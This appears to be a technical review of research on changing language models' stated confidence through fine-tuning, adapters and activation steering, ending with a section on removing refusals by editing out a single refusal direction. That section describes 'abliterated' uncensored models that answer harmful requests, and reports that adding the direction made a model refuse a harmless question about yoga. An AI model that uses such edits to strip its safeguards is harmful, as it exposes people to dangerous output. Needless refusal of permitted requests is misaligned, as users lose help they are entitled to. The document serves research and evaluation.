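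In the appendix, Li and colleagues tested a more selective alternative. They froze Llama and trained only a linear classifier, which reads the model's last internal state and outputs a confidence. Its average ECE was 0.131, compared with 0.108 for ConfTuner and 0.277 for the original model, so it achieved 86% of ConfTuner's improvement without changing the weights that produce the answers. In another test, they used the trained Llama to state confidence in answers from an unmodified GPT-4o. Average ECE was 0.097, compared with 0.164 when GPT-4o stated its own confidence.

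Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning and rewarded the whole response. If p is the stated confidence, the reward is 2p − p² for a correct answer and −p² for a wrong one. This is the same as

reward = y − (y − p)²

or one point for being right, minus the Brier penalty. A model that is right with probability η and honestly says so earns η² on average. Raising η from 0.5 to 0.6 therefore raises the reward from 0.25 to 0.36, so this method encourages the model to change its answers as well as its confidence.

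Accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%, while ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049. In a separate comparison on five sets of factual questions, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 24.5% to 27.4%, and the share of wrong answers with a confidence above 50% fell from 88.5% to 3.2%. Two supervised methods also removed most of the overconfidence, but they reduced the share of exactly correct answers to 21.1% and 22.4%. Rewarding the answer along with the confidence seems to protect accuracy better than supervised training, but it abandons the aim of leaving the answers unchanged.

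Most of the weight change was in the value and output attention matrices and in the MLP blocks. Guo and colleagues also measured KL divergence at each token and found the largest change at the confidence digit. They conclude that training left the reasoning tokens largely unaffected. But their appendix shows that most of the total divergence came from the reasoning, because it has so many more tokens. For example, if the digit contributes 1.0 and each of 300 reasoning tokens contributes 0.01, the reasoning accounts for three quarters of the total.

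In a second version, they trained the model to write a marker in the middle of its reasoning whenever it was unsure. Average accuracy over six datasets rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but the share of responses that ended with the answer line required for scoring also rose, from 58.9% to 99.9%. Dividing accuracy by this share gives an accuracy of about 30% before training and 29% after for responses with an answer line. By this rough calculation, the model learned to finish its answers but did not become more knowledgeable.

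### Training only the last layers

*Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (Hedna, Strich and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest result to a selective change. Its method trains a model while it works through a stream of questions, without the correct answers. The method prompts the frozen original model to judge whether an answer is true, compares the response with those for alternative answers, and moves the stated confidence a small step towards the result. The loss covers only the stated confidence. The method trains rank-8 adapters on the query and value matrices of the last four to eight layers, with fewer than 800,000 parameters.

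The test covered four models and 2,000 questions from GSM8K, MMLU, ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA. Accuracy stayed within 1 point of the original overall and within 3 points in each subject.

| Model | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.170 → 0.050 | 0.292 → 0.241 | 0.510 → 0.587 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.225 → 0.083 | 0.258 → 0.222 | 0.684 → 0.643 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.256 → 0.056 | 0.314 → 0.254 | 0.558 → 0.548 |
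| Phi 3.5 Mini | 0.251 → 0.110 | 0.275 → 0.251 | 0.600 → 0.521 |

ECE fell by 56–78%, but in three of the four models the stated confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. After training, Gemma and Phi had Brier scores no better than 0.25, the score a model would get by always stating 50%. Their improvement looks much like the one from always stating 60% in the worked example.

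Hedna and colleagues write that the method updates only how the model represents confidence, not how it performs tasks. The accuracy figures are encouraging but don't establish this, since the adapters stay active while the model writes later answers. With 500 questions per subject, a 3-point shift in accuracy could be noise or a real loss. The benefit also depended on the order of the questions. When the researchers reversed the order of the four subjects, ECE for the larger Llama fell only from 0.225 to 0.189.

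The model learns to match whatever confidence target it is trained on. When the researchers replaced the true-or-false signal with how consistently the model answered across ten attempts, ECE on the smaller Llama rose to 0.432, because the model often repeated the same wrong answer.

### A pre-registered failure and a later repair

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) pre-registered an experiment on Gemma 3 4B, fixing the plan and the criteria for success before seeing the results. The model answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each, and the number of correct answers to each question set its confidence target, between 5% and 95%. Cacioli trained rank-16 adapters on all seven matrices in each layer. The loss covered the model's most common answer as well as the confidence, so this design trained the answers directly.

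As planned, Cacioli kept only the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was correct, to avoid teaching the model false answers. Nearly all of these had a target confidence of 95%, because Gemma tended to get a question right either every time or never. Filtering had removed the examples of low confidence, so the model learned to state high confidence for everything.

The pre-registered experiment therefore failed. On 1,000 new questions, AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. The plan called for stopping at this point.

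In an unplanned follow-up, Cacioli removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions, and AUROC reached 0.774. In a control that shuffled the targets between questions, AUROC was 0.501, so the model had learned from the match between questions and targets, not just a new format. Cacioli reports an improvement of 0.168, with a 95% interval from 0.132 to 0.203, although the two AUROC scores being compared differ by 0.220. The gain is large either way, but it comes from one training run on one model, and Cacioli calls it exploratory.

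The repaired model was not well calibrated. It stated a confidence of 5% or 95% almost every time. Its answers were right 77% of the time when it stated 95% and 22% of the time when it stated 5%, which gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.18. A developer could fix most of this by replacing 95% with 77% and 5% with 22% after the model has answered.

The repair did not restore accuracy, which was 49.7%. The first run lost just as much accuracy without the 893 questions with false answers that the second run included, so something else in the fine-tuning probably caused the loss. The shuffled model's accuracy on these trivia questions would help show whether the confidence targets contributed, but Cacioli doesn't report it.

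On MMLU, which was not in the training data, reported accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4% for the repaired model, while the shuffled model scored 56.1%. Cacioli takes this as evidence that correct confidence targets caused the gain. However, the scoring program could read only 66 of the shuffled model's 498 answers, compared with 470 of the repaired model's. The percentages fit these counts only if unreadable answers are excluded, so 56.1% means 37 correct out of 66. Over all 498 questions, the repaired model got 73% right. Its gain may have come from a more concise answer format, and the shuffled model gave too few readable answers to test this.

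### When other training changes stated confidence

Conversely, training a model on facts unrelated to confidence can change the confidence it states. Prashant and colleagues, who taught Qwen3-4B facts about invented authors, also asked the model for its confidence from 0 to 100 on TruthfulQA. On a scale where the worst Brier score is 100, standard fine-tuning raised the score by 14.7 points and LoRA by 14.9. FINCH, their method of taking smaller steps on difficult batches, raised it by 9.1. All three methods taught the new facts about equally well.

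Some of this damage follows from lower accuracy. If a model states 90% confidence for every answer, each percentage point of lost accuracy adds 0.8 points to its Brier score. Standard fine-tuning lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA by 13.9 points, which would account for 11 of the 14.7 points added to the Brier score. The model was wrong more often and may have been about as confident as before. FINCH lowered accuracy by only 2.6 points, which would account for 2 of its 9.1 points, so the stated confidence itself probably got worse.

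A later update can therefore undo calibration even if nobody intended it to. FINCH left the average score on four general benchmarks almost unchanged, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the problem. It is safer to measure calibration again after every round of training, or to train confidence last.

### Using a confidence adapter on a newer model

Like an introspection adapter, a confidence adapter could be attached only when the developer asks for a report, so it wouldn't change the model's answers. But it would be much less useful if every update to the model required a new adapter.

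In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge* (September 2026), Wang, Hofweber and colleagues tested whether an adapter trained on early checkpoints still works on later ones, using checkpoints from the main training of three open models. For Olmo 3 7B, they used trivia questions to train an adapter on checkpoints from the first 30% of training, then applied it to checkpoints from 40% onwards. Its AUROC on the later checkpoints was 0.880, almost as good as the 0.890 of one trained directly on those checkpoints. The gap was larger for Olmo 3 32B (0.860 and 0.898) and Marin 8B (0.834 and 0.901).

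These scores make the transfer look better than it is, because a model tends to know the same common facts at every stage. Copying the early checkpoint's confidence in its own answers and ignoring the later model still gave an AUROC of 0.839 for Olmo 3 7B. Wang and colleagues therefore looked at questions that one checkpoint answered correctly and another answered wrongly. On these questions, copying the confidence gives an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because the copied number stays the same when the model's knowledge changes.

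| Model | Adapter from earlier checkpoints | Adapter from the tested checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.748 | 0.795 |
| Marin 8B | 0.806 | 0.840 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.688 | 0.827 |

The older adapters respond to the newer model's knowledge, but less reliably. For Olmo 3 32B, having the early checkpoint judge the later one's answers worked slightly better (0.716), which suggests that the adapter used little of the later model's internal state. Training one adapter on several checkpoints at once raised Marin's score from 0.642 to 0.806 but made no difference for Olmo 3 7B.

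Adapters also transferred much better to later checkpoints than to earlier ones. In a single run on Olmo 3 7B, an adapter trained on the 10% checkpoint scored 0.870 on the finished model, while one trained on the finished model scored 0.671 on the 10% checkpoint. Wang and colleagues suggest that features present early in training tend to persist, whereas an adapter trained late may rely on features the early model lacked.

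However, an adapter that works on one version of a model may not work on the next. The researchers trained an adapter with correct labels on one checkpoint and random labels on the next. It worked as well as before on the first checkpoint but generally failed on the second. These tests all used factual questions and models that had not yet been trained as assistants, so they do not show whether an adapter would still work after the fine-tuning that turns a model into a product. A developer who reuses an adapter should test it on questions that the new version answers differently from the old one, because the overall score can stay high even when the adapter fails on those questions.

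## Changing stated confidence from inside the network

Most of the training methods in the previous section changed the model's answers to some degree. Activation steering can be far more local. A researcher can add a vector at one layer and one token, then check whether this changes the model's stated confidence, its answer, or its later behavior.

### Building a confidence vector

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied the company's open model Gemma 3 27B. They showed Gemma a trivia question and its earlier answer, then asked it to choose one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". To make a confidence vector, they averaged the activations at a chosen layer and token for the 25 answers with the highest stated confidence, then subtracted the average for the 25 with the lowest. All 50 answers were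 correct, so the vector could not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. They scaled it to 3% of the length of the activations at that layer, multiplied it by 2 or 5, and added it at a single token while Gemma rated its answers to other questions. Subtracting the vector should lower the stated confidence.

The two groups of questions may still differ in subject or difficulty. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, avoided this by asking each question with 11 different prompts. Ten of the prompts included a note about confidence, such as one telling the model it was extremely uncertain about its mathematical abilities. For each question, they took the average activations when the model stated confidence above 75% and subtracted the average when it stated confidence below 25%. They then averaged these differences over all questions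 to get a vector. This cancels out topic and difficulty, but the vector may partly encode obedience to a request for caution.

Without steering, Llama 3.1 8B stated an average confidence of 45% on mathematics problems. This average ranged from 18% to 86% as Miao and Ungar varied the strength of the steering vectors.

### Where the stated number comes from

A model could work out its confidence as soon as it finishes an answer, or only when asked. To find out which, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma at different tokens in the prompt. A newline follows the answer, and the prompt ends with a colon, after which Gemma states its confidence. The activations at a token depend only on that token and earlier ones, so the activations at the newline cannot depend on the request for a confidence rating, which comes later.

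Steering at the newline strongly shifted the stated confidence, with the largest effect in layers 21 to 25 of Gemma's 62. Steering at the final colon worked best in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the colon just before the answer or at the token after the newline had no clear effect. This suggests that information about confidence gathers just after the answer and reaches the final colon later.

Steering shows only that a vector can change the stated confidence, so the researchers also tested what the model normally uses to produce it. They replaced the activations at the newline with those from another question, leaving the text unchanged. Stated confidence fell when the new activations came from a low-confidence answer and rose when they came from a high-confidence one. Swaps between answers with similar confidence changed it less. In another test, they hid the answer by replacing the initial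 activations of its tokens with averages, and Gemma's stated confidence fell to the lowest level. Restoring the original activations at the newline in one layer brought back part of the lost confidence.

They also blocked attention between particular tokens. With a short prompt, preventing the final colon from attending to the question and answer changed the stated number about 10% of the time, no more than in a control. Preventing it from attending to the newline changed the number about 21% of the time. With the original prompt, which has more than a hundred tokens between the newline and the colon, blocking attention to the newline made no difference, probably because the information could reach the colon through other tokens. The newline is therefore an important store of confidence information but not the only one. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model, overwriting the newline with average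 activations had no effect, and much of the information was spread through the reasoning text.

The stored information includes more than how probable the answer was. Six summaries of the probabilities Gemma assigned to the answer's tokens explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence. Activations at the newline explained a further 38%.

### Why a later change cannot alter the answer

A model writes from left to right. The probability that it gives answer a, made up of tokens a₁ to aₙ, to prompt x is

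π(a | x) = π(a₁ | x) · π(a₂ | x, a₁) · … · π(aₙ | x, a₁ … aₙ₋₁)

Each factor depends only on activations at earlier tokens, so a vector that the researcher adds after aₙ affects none of the factors and cannot change the answer. This guarantee is stronger than any benchmark result because it follows from the architecture and has no margin of error.

In the experiments on Gemma, the prompt already contained the answer, so steering could not have changed it. The experiments show which tokens influence the stated number, but not how steering before the answer would affect accuracy if the model still had to write the answer.

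The guarantee also doesn't apply after the answer. Later tokens can attend to the altered activations and to the number the model has just written, so its later behavior can still change.

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma judge its own trivia answers and then try again, which raised its accuracy from 75.5% to 79.2%. Gemma recognised 32% of its wrong answers as wrong and changed nearly all of those, but it changed only 27% of the wrong answers it had approved. Activations at the newline predicted these judgements better than the stated confidence did. When the researchers hid the answer, restoring those activations also restored Gemma's ability to detect errors. Changing those activations only to lower the stated confidence could therefore also affect whether the model catches its own mistakes.

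A developer can avoid this by asking for the confidence rating in a copy of the conversation, steering only the copy, and then discarding the copy. The original conversation continues unchanged unless a person or program acts on the rating.

### The directions for correctness and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar wanted to know why stated confidence is often far from a model's real accuracy. They fitted a linear formula that predicts from a model's activations how often the model will answer a question correctly over 50 attempts. In Qwen2.5-7B, the predictions correlated at 0.80 with measured accuracy, although the prompt did not mention confidence. A second formula predicted stated confidence. The two formulas' directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer.

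If u is the direction for correctness and v the steering vector, then steering changes the reading along u to

(h + αv) · u = h · u + α(v · u)

where h is the original activation. When v and u are perpendicular, the last term is zero and the reading stays the same *at that layer*. Later layers are not linear and can combine the two. The small cosine is also less informative than it looks, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in size. Better evidence comes from removing directions. After Miao and Ungar removed ten directions related to correctness, the formula for stated confidence kept 96% to 99% of its explanatory power. Removing ten directions related to stated confidence left the formula for correctness with 72% to 96%, so the separation is substantial but not complete.

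The relationship also depends on the prompt. Using directions built by subtraction, Miao and Ungar found a cosine similarity of up to +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, and as low as −0.63 when the prompt asked it to rate its confidence and solve the problem. They call this "reasoning contamination". But they recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the request to do both seems enough to cause the reversal.

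When the researchers steered models that were both rating their confidence and solving the problem, accuracy fell further the more they shifted the stated confidence, though they don't report by how much. Their prompt asked for the rating first and the solution second, so the intervention came before the solution and could affect it. Their usual method also adds the vector at every token the model generates, which would include the solution. The loss could come from the opposed directions or from any disturbance of that size. Steering with a random vector of equal length would help distinguish these explanations.

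The researchers therefore separated the tasks. The model solves the problem in one run without steering. In another run it only states its confidence, and the researchers choose the steering strength for each question so that the stated number matches the accuracy their formula predicts. Expected calibration error fell from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points for Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral 7B and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen. These figures compare the average of 50 confidence statements with the share of 50 solutions that were correct, so they can't be compared with the single-answer errors in the previous section.

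This change is selective because the run that solves the problem never contains the vector. But the formula has already produced the number the model is supposed to state, so a developer could show users that number directly and skip the steering.

### The confidence that guides abstention

Other experiments tested whether a model's internal confidence affects what it does. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B difficult factual questions with four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain. They built a vector from 50 questions that Gemma answered correctly. They took the average activations when Gemma preferred its answer to abstaining by a wide margin, and subtracted the average when the margin was narrow. They then added this vector to the activations at the last token before the answer.

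Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% with the low-confidence steering and 53.7% with the high-confidence steering. Accuracy may have fallen because Gemma was answering harder questions, so the drop does not show that it knew less. Because Gemma answered far more questions with the high-confidence steering, wrong answers rose from about 14% of all questions to 43%. The additional answers were right about half the time, roughly twice the rate expected from guessing.

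The researchers attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence from abstaining to answering, and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. This split is weak evidence for two separate stages, because Gemma always chose the option with the highest probability. Shifting probability from "abstain" to an answer is therefore almost the same as changing the decision.

The vector came from the probabilities of the options, and Gemma stated no confidence during the steering test. The experiment therefore shows that one kind of internal confidence controls abstention, but not that changing *stated* confidence would affect it. In four models, stated confidence helped predict abstention even after the researchers accounted for the option probabilities, but this is only a correlation.

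In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), eight models answered questions and rated their confidence, with no mention of abstaining. Later, each model saw its answer again and decided whether to show it to a user or reply "I don't know". On average, stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by 0.16 AUROC.

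Stated confidence would predict abstention better than correctness even if it were purely an estimate of correctness. If a model abstains whenever that estimate falls below a threshold, the estimate will predict abstention perfectly and correctness only imperfectly. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the answer's probability could explain. In the four models that answered without reasoning, the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). This test relies on the answer's probability capturing most of the model's information about whether the answer is correct. That assumption is reasonable for these models but less so for reasoning models, whose uncertainty is spread over a long text.

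Kumaran then steered Gemma 4 31B with a vector specific to stated confidence. If v is the vector built from stated confidence and u is a unit vector in the direction built from answer probabilities, the part of v that does not overlap with u is

w = v − (v · u)u

Kumaran added w at the last token of the prompt that asked Gemma for its decision. Steering towards low confidence made Gemma abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because Gemma normally abstained only about 15% of the time. Gemma's original answer could not change because it was already in the prompt.

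This is the clearest evidence in these studies that a direction for stated confidence also influences what the model does. It comes from one model and 200 test questions. Kumaran chose the smallest steering strength that had a reliable effect, so a comparison with random vectors of equal length would be useful. The same test was impractical in Gemma 3 because the two original vectors were too similar to separate. Kumaran argues only that the number and the decision depend on a shared internal state, not that writing down a low number makes the model abstain.

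### Backtracking without a change in the stated number

Dharshan Kumaran is the first author of all four DeepMind studies, and most of their internal experiments used Gemma models. *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from another group and other models. They studied three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, which often reach an answer, write "Wait" or "But", and go back to check it. In about 87% of the reasoning texts, the model proposed only one distinct answer, yet it stated an answer about eight times on average.

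Cheng and colleagues built a confidence vector by asking the model, after each proposed answer, to rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They built a commitment vector by subtracting the average activations at earlier proposals from the average at the final proposal, after which the model stopped. The table shows the difference between steering down and steering up with each vector.

| Model | Vector | Probability of backtracking (points) | Stated confidence (0 to 9) |
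|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | Commitment | 56 | 1.1 |
| Olmo 3 32B | Confidence | 59 | 4.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Commitment | 64 | 1.2 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Confidence | 65 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | Commitment | 81 | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | Confidence | 74 | 6.1 |

The commitment vector changed backtracking about as much as the confidence vector did, but moved the stated confidence rating only 9% to 29% as far. Most of that difference comes from steering downwards. When steering upwards, the commitment vector raised the rating a third to three fifths as much, partly because many ratings were already close to the maximum of 9.

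A developer who wants to change only the stated number needs a vector that moves the number without changing behaviour. Here, the vector that moved the number also changed behaviour, while the other vector changed behaviour but left the number mostly alone. The two vectors were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03 in the layers where the confidence vector best controlled backtracking. Nearly perpendicular vectors can therefore affect the same behaviour, so the small cosine that Miao and Ungar found does not prove that steering stated confidence leaves other behaviour unchanged.

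Steering during the reasoning can also change the answer. When Cheng and colleagues steered weakly towards confidence from the first token, responses became 8% to 20% shorter and average accuracy over five tests fell by 0.4 to 2.3 points. Olmo's accuracy on a mathematics competition fell from 80.8% to 75.8%, although with only 30 problems the drop could be chance. When they started steering after 5,000 tokens, average accuracy changed by between −0.7 and +0.4 points, but responses became only 3% to 10% shorter.

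### Several quantities called confidence

These results don't conflict, because "confidence" covers several quantities. A model has a probability for each possible answer, information about how likely it is to be right, a tendency to stand by an answer or reconsider it, and a number it states when asked how confident it is. These quantities overlap, but an intervention can change one much more than another.

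Miao and Ungar's finding that stated confidence is largely separate from correctness is therefore compatible with Kumaran's finding that it is closely tied to commitment. Changing stated confidence may leave a model's knowledge intact and still affect whether it abstains, checks its work or asks for help. To detect these effects, a developer has to let the model abstain and revise its answer, which a test with one compulsory answer per question does not allow.

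### From steering to permanent training

The vector leaves the answer unchanged only because it is added afterward. If a developer wrote it permanently into a layer, it would also act on the question, the reasoning and the answer. For the same reason, Jang and colleagues' training on the confidence statement alone could still change the solutions.

Training also might not use the direction that a researcher steered. To lower the stated number, it could change how the model reads the stored information at the final colon, change the information itself, or make the model solve problems differently. Only the first would be close to a change in wording alone. Cheng and colleagues point out that a direction can control backtracking even if models don't naturally use it that way. Strong steering can also push a model outside its normal range. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that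 Qwen3-32B returned empty responses at some strengths and layers when steered to remark that it might be in a test.

The directions may still work after further training. Miao and Ungar used a vector from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B to move the average stated confidence of the assistant-trained version between 11% and 96%. But the layers where steering works can change. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), the strongest responses to steering were scattered across layers in base models but concentrated in a few layers after supervised fine-tuning. A developer who finds a selective intervention in one version of a model should therefore locate it again after each round of training, and measure abstention and self-correction along with stated confidence.

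## Removing or adding refusals

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. In each one, a single direction in the activations largely determined whether the model refused. Suppressing this direction made the models far more willing to answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B with the direction added replied to a request for three health benefits of yoga by saying that such information could be dangerous.

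The paper describes an edit that "surgically disables refusal with minimal effect on other capabilities". This encouraged a belief that refusals are a separate part of a model that someone could remove without changing the rest. Models edited this way, often called "abliterated" or "uncensored", are now common among open models.

However, Arditi and colleagues did not know what the direction represents, and suggest it could be harm or danger instead of refusal. They also found that it responds to harmful requests in base models, which have not been trained to refuse. If it represents danger in general, removing it could affect any task in which a model weighs risks.

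A short calculation shows how. Let v be the refusal direction and u the direction for some other trait, such as caution, both of length 1. Removing v from an activation x changes the reading along u to

u · x′ = u · x − (v · x)(v · u)

As with steering, the other trait stays the same at that layer if v and u are perpendicular. If v · x is 2 and v · u is 0.1, the trait's reading falls by 0.2. If v · x is also 2 in another model but v · u is −0.1, the reading rises by 0.2. The same edit can therefore lower a trait in one model and raise it in another, even on prompts that neither would refuse.

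### Capability losses by benchmark

Across the 13 models, average scores fell by 0.5 points on MMLU, 0.3 on the science questions in ARC and 0.8 on GSM8K. Most of these changes were within the noise, although Qwen 7B lost 6.3 points on GSM8K. On TruthfulQA, however, scores fell in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points, with an average of 3.2. If the edit had no effect on this test, all 13 scores would fall by chance about once in 8,000 tries.

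Arditi and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA includes questions about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to subjects that models refuse. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama 3 8B rejected the premise, while the edited version called this "the eternal question" and listed reasons for a cover-up. Contradicting a user is a mild form of non-compliance, so the edit may have weakened the model's tendency to contradict users as well as its tendency to refuse. A developer who only wanted fewer refusals would still count this as damage.

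The size of the loss also depends on the editing method. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, compared three methods on three models with known original scores. The table gives GSM8K accuracy in percent.

| Model | Original | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 44.6 | 40.1 | 43.6 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.5 | 48.4 | 47.6 | 48.3 |
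| Yi 1.5 9B | 70.9 | 52.1 | 72.4 | 70.5 |

Yi's mathematics score fell 18.8 points with one method, about ten standard errors, and rose 1.5 with another, which is within the noise. No model lost more than 1.6 points on MMLU or on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. Young suggests that refusals and mathematical reasoning may share some of the same internal mechanisms. But two of the three edits did not noticeably lower Yi's mathematics score, so any overlap must depend on what each edit changed. The less damaging methods may also have removed fewer refusals, but Young gives refusal rates after editing for only one method. Each result comes from a single run.

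For that method, Young also measured KL divergence on the first token of replies to 100 harmless prompts. DeepSeek had the lowest divergence of the eight models tested, 0.043, but lost 4.5 points on GSM8K. Mistral's divergence was about seven times as high, at 0.317, and its GSM8K score hardly changed. A small shift in how replies begin is therefore weak evidence that a long calculation later in the reply will be unaffected.

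Losses seem to be larger in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) tested four of them on AIME 2025 (a mathematics competition), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and BBEH Mini (difficult reasoning puzzles). The edited models did worse in ten of the twelve comparisons, typically by 5% to 30% of the original score, so a model that had scored 60% would drop to between 57% and 42%. Individual results are noisy, because AIME has only 30 problems, but ten declines out of twelve are unlikely to be chance.

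One reason may be that these models partly decide whether to refuse while they reason. When Yamaguchi and colleagues held the reasoning text fixed, the final decision became much more predictable. An edit that acts throughout the reasoning also acts while the model works through mathematics problems. With one version of the edit, GPT-OSS-20B left 40% of its replies to a set of harmful prompts unfinished, up from 2%, and some of its reasoning turned into loops or gibberish. The benchmark scores come from another version, which caused far fewer unfinished replies.

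### What a battery without the sensitive test would miss

*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of how the choice of tests can determine the conclusion. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models, and edited one of its models at 24 strengths. The table shows four of these, along with a version of Gemma 3 12B edited by someone else. Changes are percentages of the original score, so a fall from 60 to 54 points counts as −10%.

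| Model and KL divergence | GSM8K | Following instructions (IFEval) | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EdgeRunner 20B, 0.21 | +1.1 | +4.2 | −3.0 | −3.8 | −6.9 |
| EdgeRunner 20B, 0.43 | +0.3 | +4.4 | −2.2 | −3.4 | −13.0 |
| EdgeRunner 20B, 1.22 | +0.8 | +5.8 | −7.8 | −11.8 | −17.3 |
| EdgeRunner 20B, 2.62 | −1.7 | +6.8 | −10.4 | −14.6 | −21.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B, 0.10 | −18.2 | −8.0 | −17.7 | −27.8 | −17.1 |

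GSM8K scores did not fall significantly at any edit strength. At the highest strength, however, TruthfulQA scores fell by 21.8%, and scores on the company's ten specialised tests, on subjects such as combat medicine and logistics, fell by 34% on average. An evaluator who used only GSM8K and IFEval would have missed these losses and concluded that even the strongest edit preserved mathematics and improved instruction following.

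A broader set of tests would have detected the damage from the strongest edits but could easily have missed the damage from a moderate one. At a divergence of 0.43, the TruthfulQA score had fallen by 13.0%, while no other general test score had fallen by more than 3.4%. The researchers used a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, so the model did not have to refuse or contradict anyone to score well. The fall probably reflects more than a reluctance to challenge users.

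TruthfulQA is not the most sensitive test for every model. The edited Gemma had a lower KL divergence than any version in the table, but it lost 18.2% on GSM8K and 27.8% on GPQA Diamond. A developer who concluded from the EdgeRunner results that editing would not harm mathematics would have been wrong about Gemma. FitzGerald and colleagues also read questions that their original model answered correctly and a heavily edited version did not. The edited model's reasoning was as long as the original's but wrong more often, and they found no major pattern that would have told them which questions to test.

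### More optimism in decisions without refusals

Capability tests can also miss a change in disposition. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) looked for such a change using a task that gives a model nothing to refuse. Fafuła, an independent researcher, runs a simulated investment fund for the Warsaw Stock Exchange. In each trial, a model played the fund's research director. It read reports from four analysts and the transcript of a debate, then predicted whether a share would rise or fall. It also gave a time horizon, its confidence from 0 to 1, and one sentence arguing against its own decision.

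The study used official versions of Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B, and an edited version of each from the same supplier. Each of the four models made five decisions on each of 60 shares in each of 18 weeks, or 21,600 decisions in total. The original and edited models saw identical reports and instructions. None of the models refused, so the edit had no refusals to remove, and any difference between a model and its edited version is a side effect.

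The table shows how far each edited model differed from its original, with 95% intervals.

| Measure | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that predicted a rise (points) | +12.2 (8.5 to 16.0) | +7.4 (5.0 to 9.7) |
| Average stated confidence (0 to 1) | −0.008 (−0.010 to −0.006) | +0.109 (0.097 to 0.120) |
| Length of the argument against itself (words) | +4.0 (3.8 to 4.2) | +7.4 (7.1 to 7.7) |
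| Words of uncertainty, per 100 words | −0.95 (−1.11 to −0.80) | −2.17 (−2.25 to −2.09) |
| Concessions such as "although", per 100 words | +1.39 (1.31 to 1.48) | +1.00 (0.88 to 1.12) |

Both edited models made more optimistic predictions. For Gemma, the difference was about seven more predicted rises among the 60 shares each week. The market's rise over the period cannot explain the gap, because both models in each pair were given the same reports. In weeks when the market fell, the gap was still 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen, and it appeared in 16 of the 18 weeks for each pair.

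Average stated confidence rose by 11 percentage points in Qwen but fell by less than one in Gemma. If removing refusals simply made models bolder, it should have risen in both. Gemma's change was easier to see at the low end, where the share of its decisions with a confidence of 0.60 or less grew from 16% to 30%. The calculation with v and u would allow for opposite shifts, but Fafuła leaves measuring those angles to later work.

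The decisions stayed as stable as before, with all five predictions agreeing in 91% to 95% of cases in both the original and edited models. Gemma therefore stated low confidence more often without its predictions becoming less consistent. This is one of the clearest cases of stated confidence changing separately from a behaviour it might seem to describe. But the models had to predict a rise or a fall, so they could not abstain or ask for more information, which the work on confidence directions suggests would be more likely to change.

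Lost capability does not explain the results well. All replies were in the required format, and Qwen followed the other instructions equally well before and after the edit, even though it became much more optimistic. Gemma got slightly worse at one instruction, which asked for a concrete event that would reverse its decision. It named a specific price or level in 85% of replies, down from 95%.

Neither edited model was a better investor. On the shares of large companies, the edited Gemma gained 0.57% a week when the market rose, while the original lost 0.04%. When the market fell, the edited model lost 0.61% and the original gained 0.05%. The market rose in 12 of the 18 weeks, so a developer who looked only at total profit could have mistaken the edited model's optimism for skill.

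### The chat-template fault and other limits

Fafuła's first run of the edited Gemma used an outdated chat template from the supplier's files. The template put the system prompt inside the punctuation of a programming list and turned its line breaks into visible symbols, so the edited model received a garbled version of the original model's instructions. Fafuła found the error by comparing the prompts token by token, discarded the run, and repeated all 5,400 decisions with the official template. The results above come only from the repeat.

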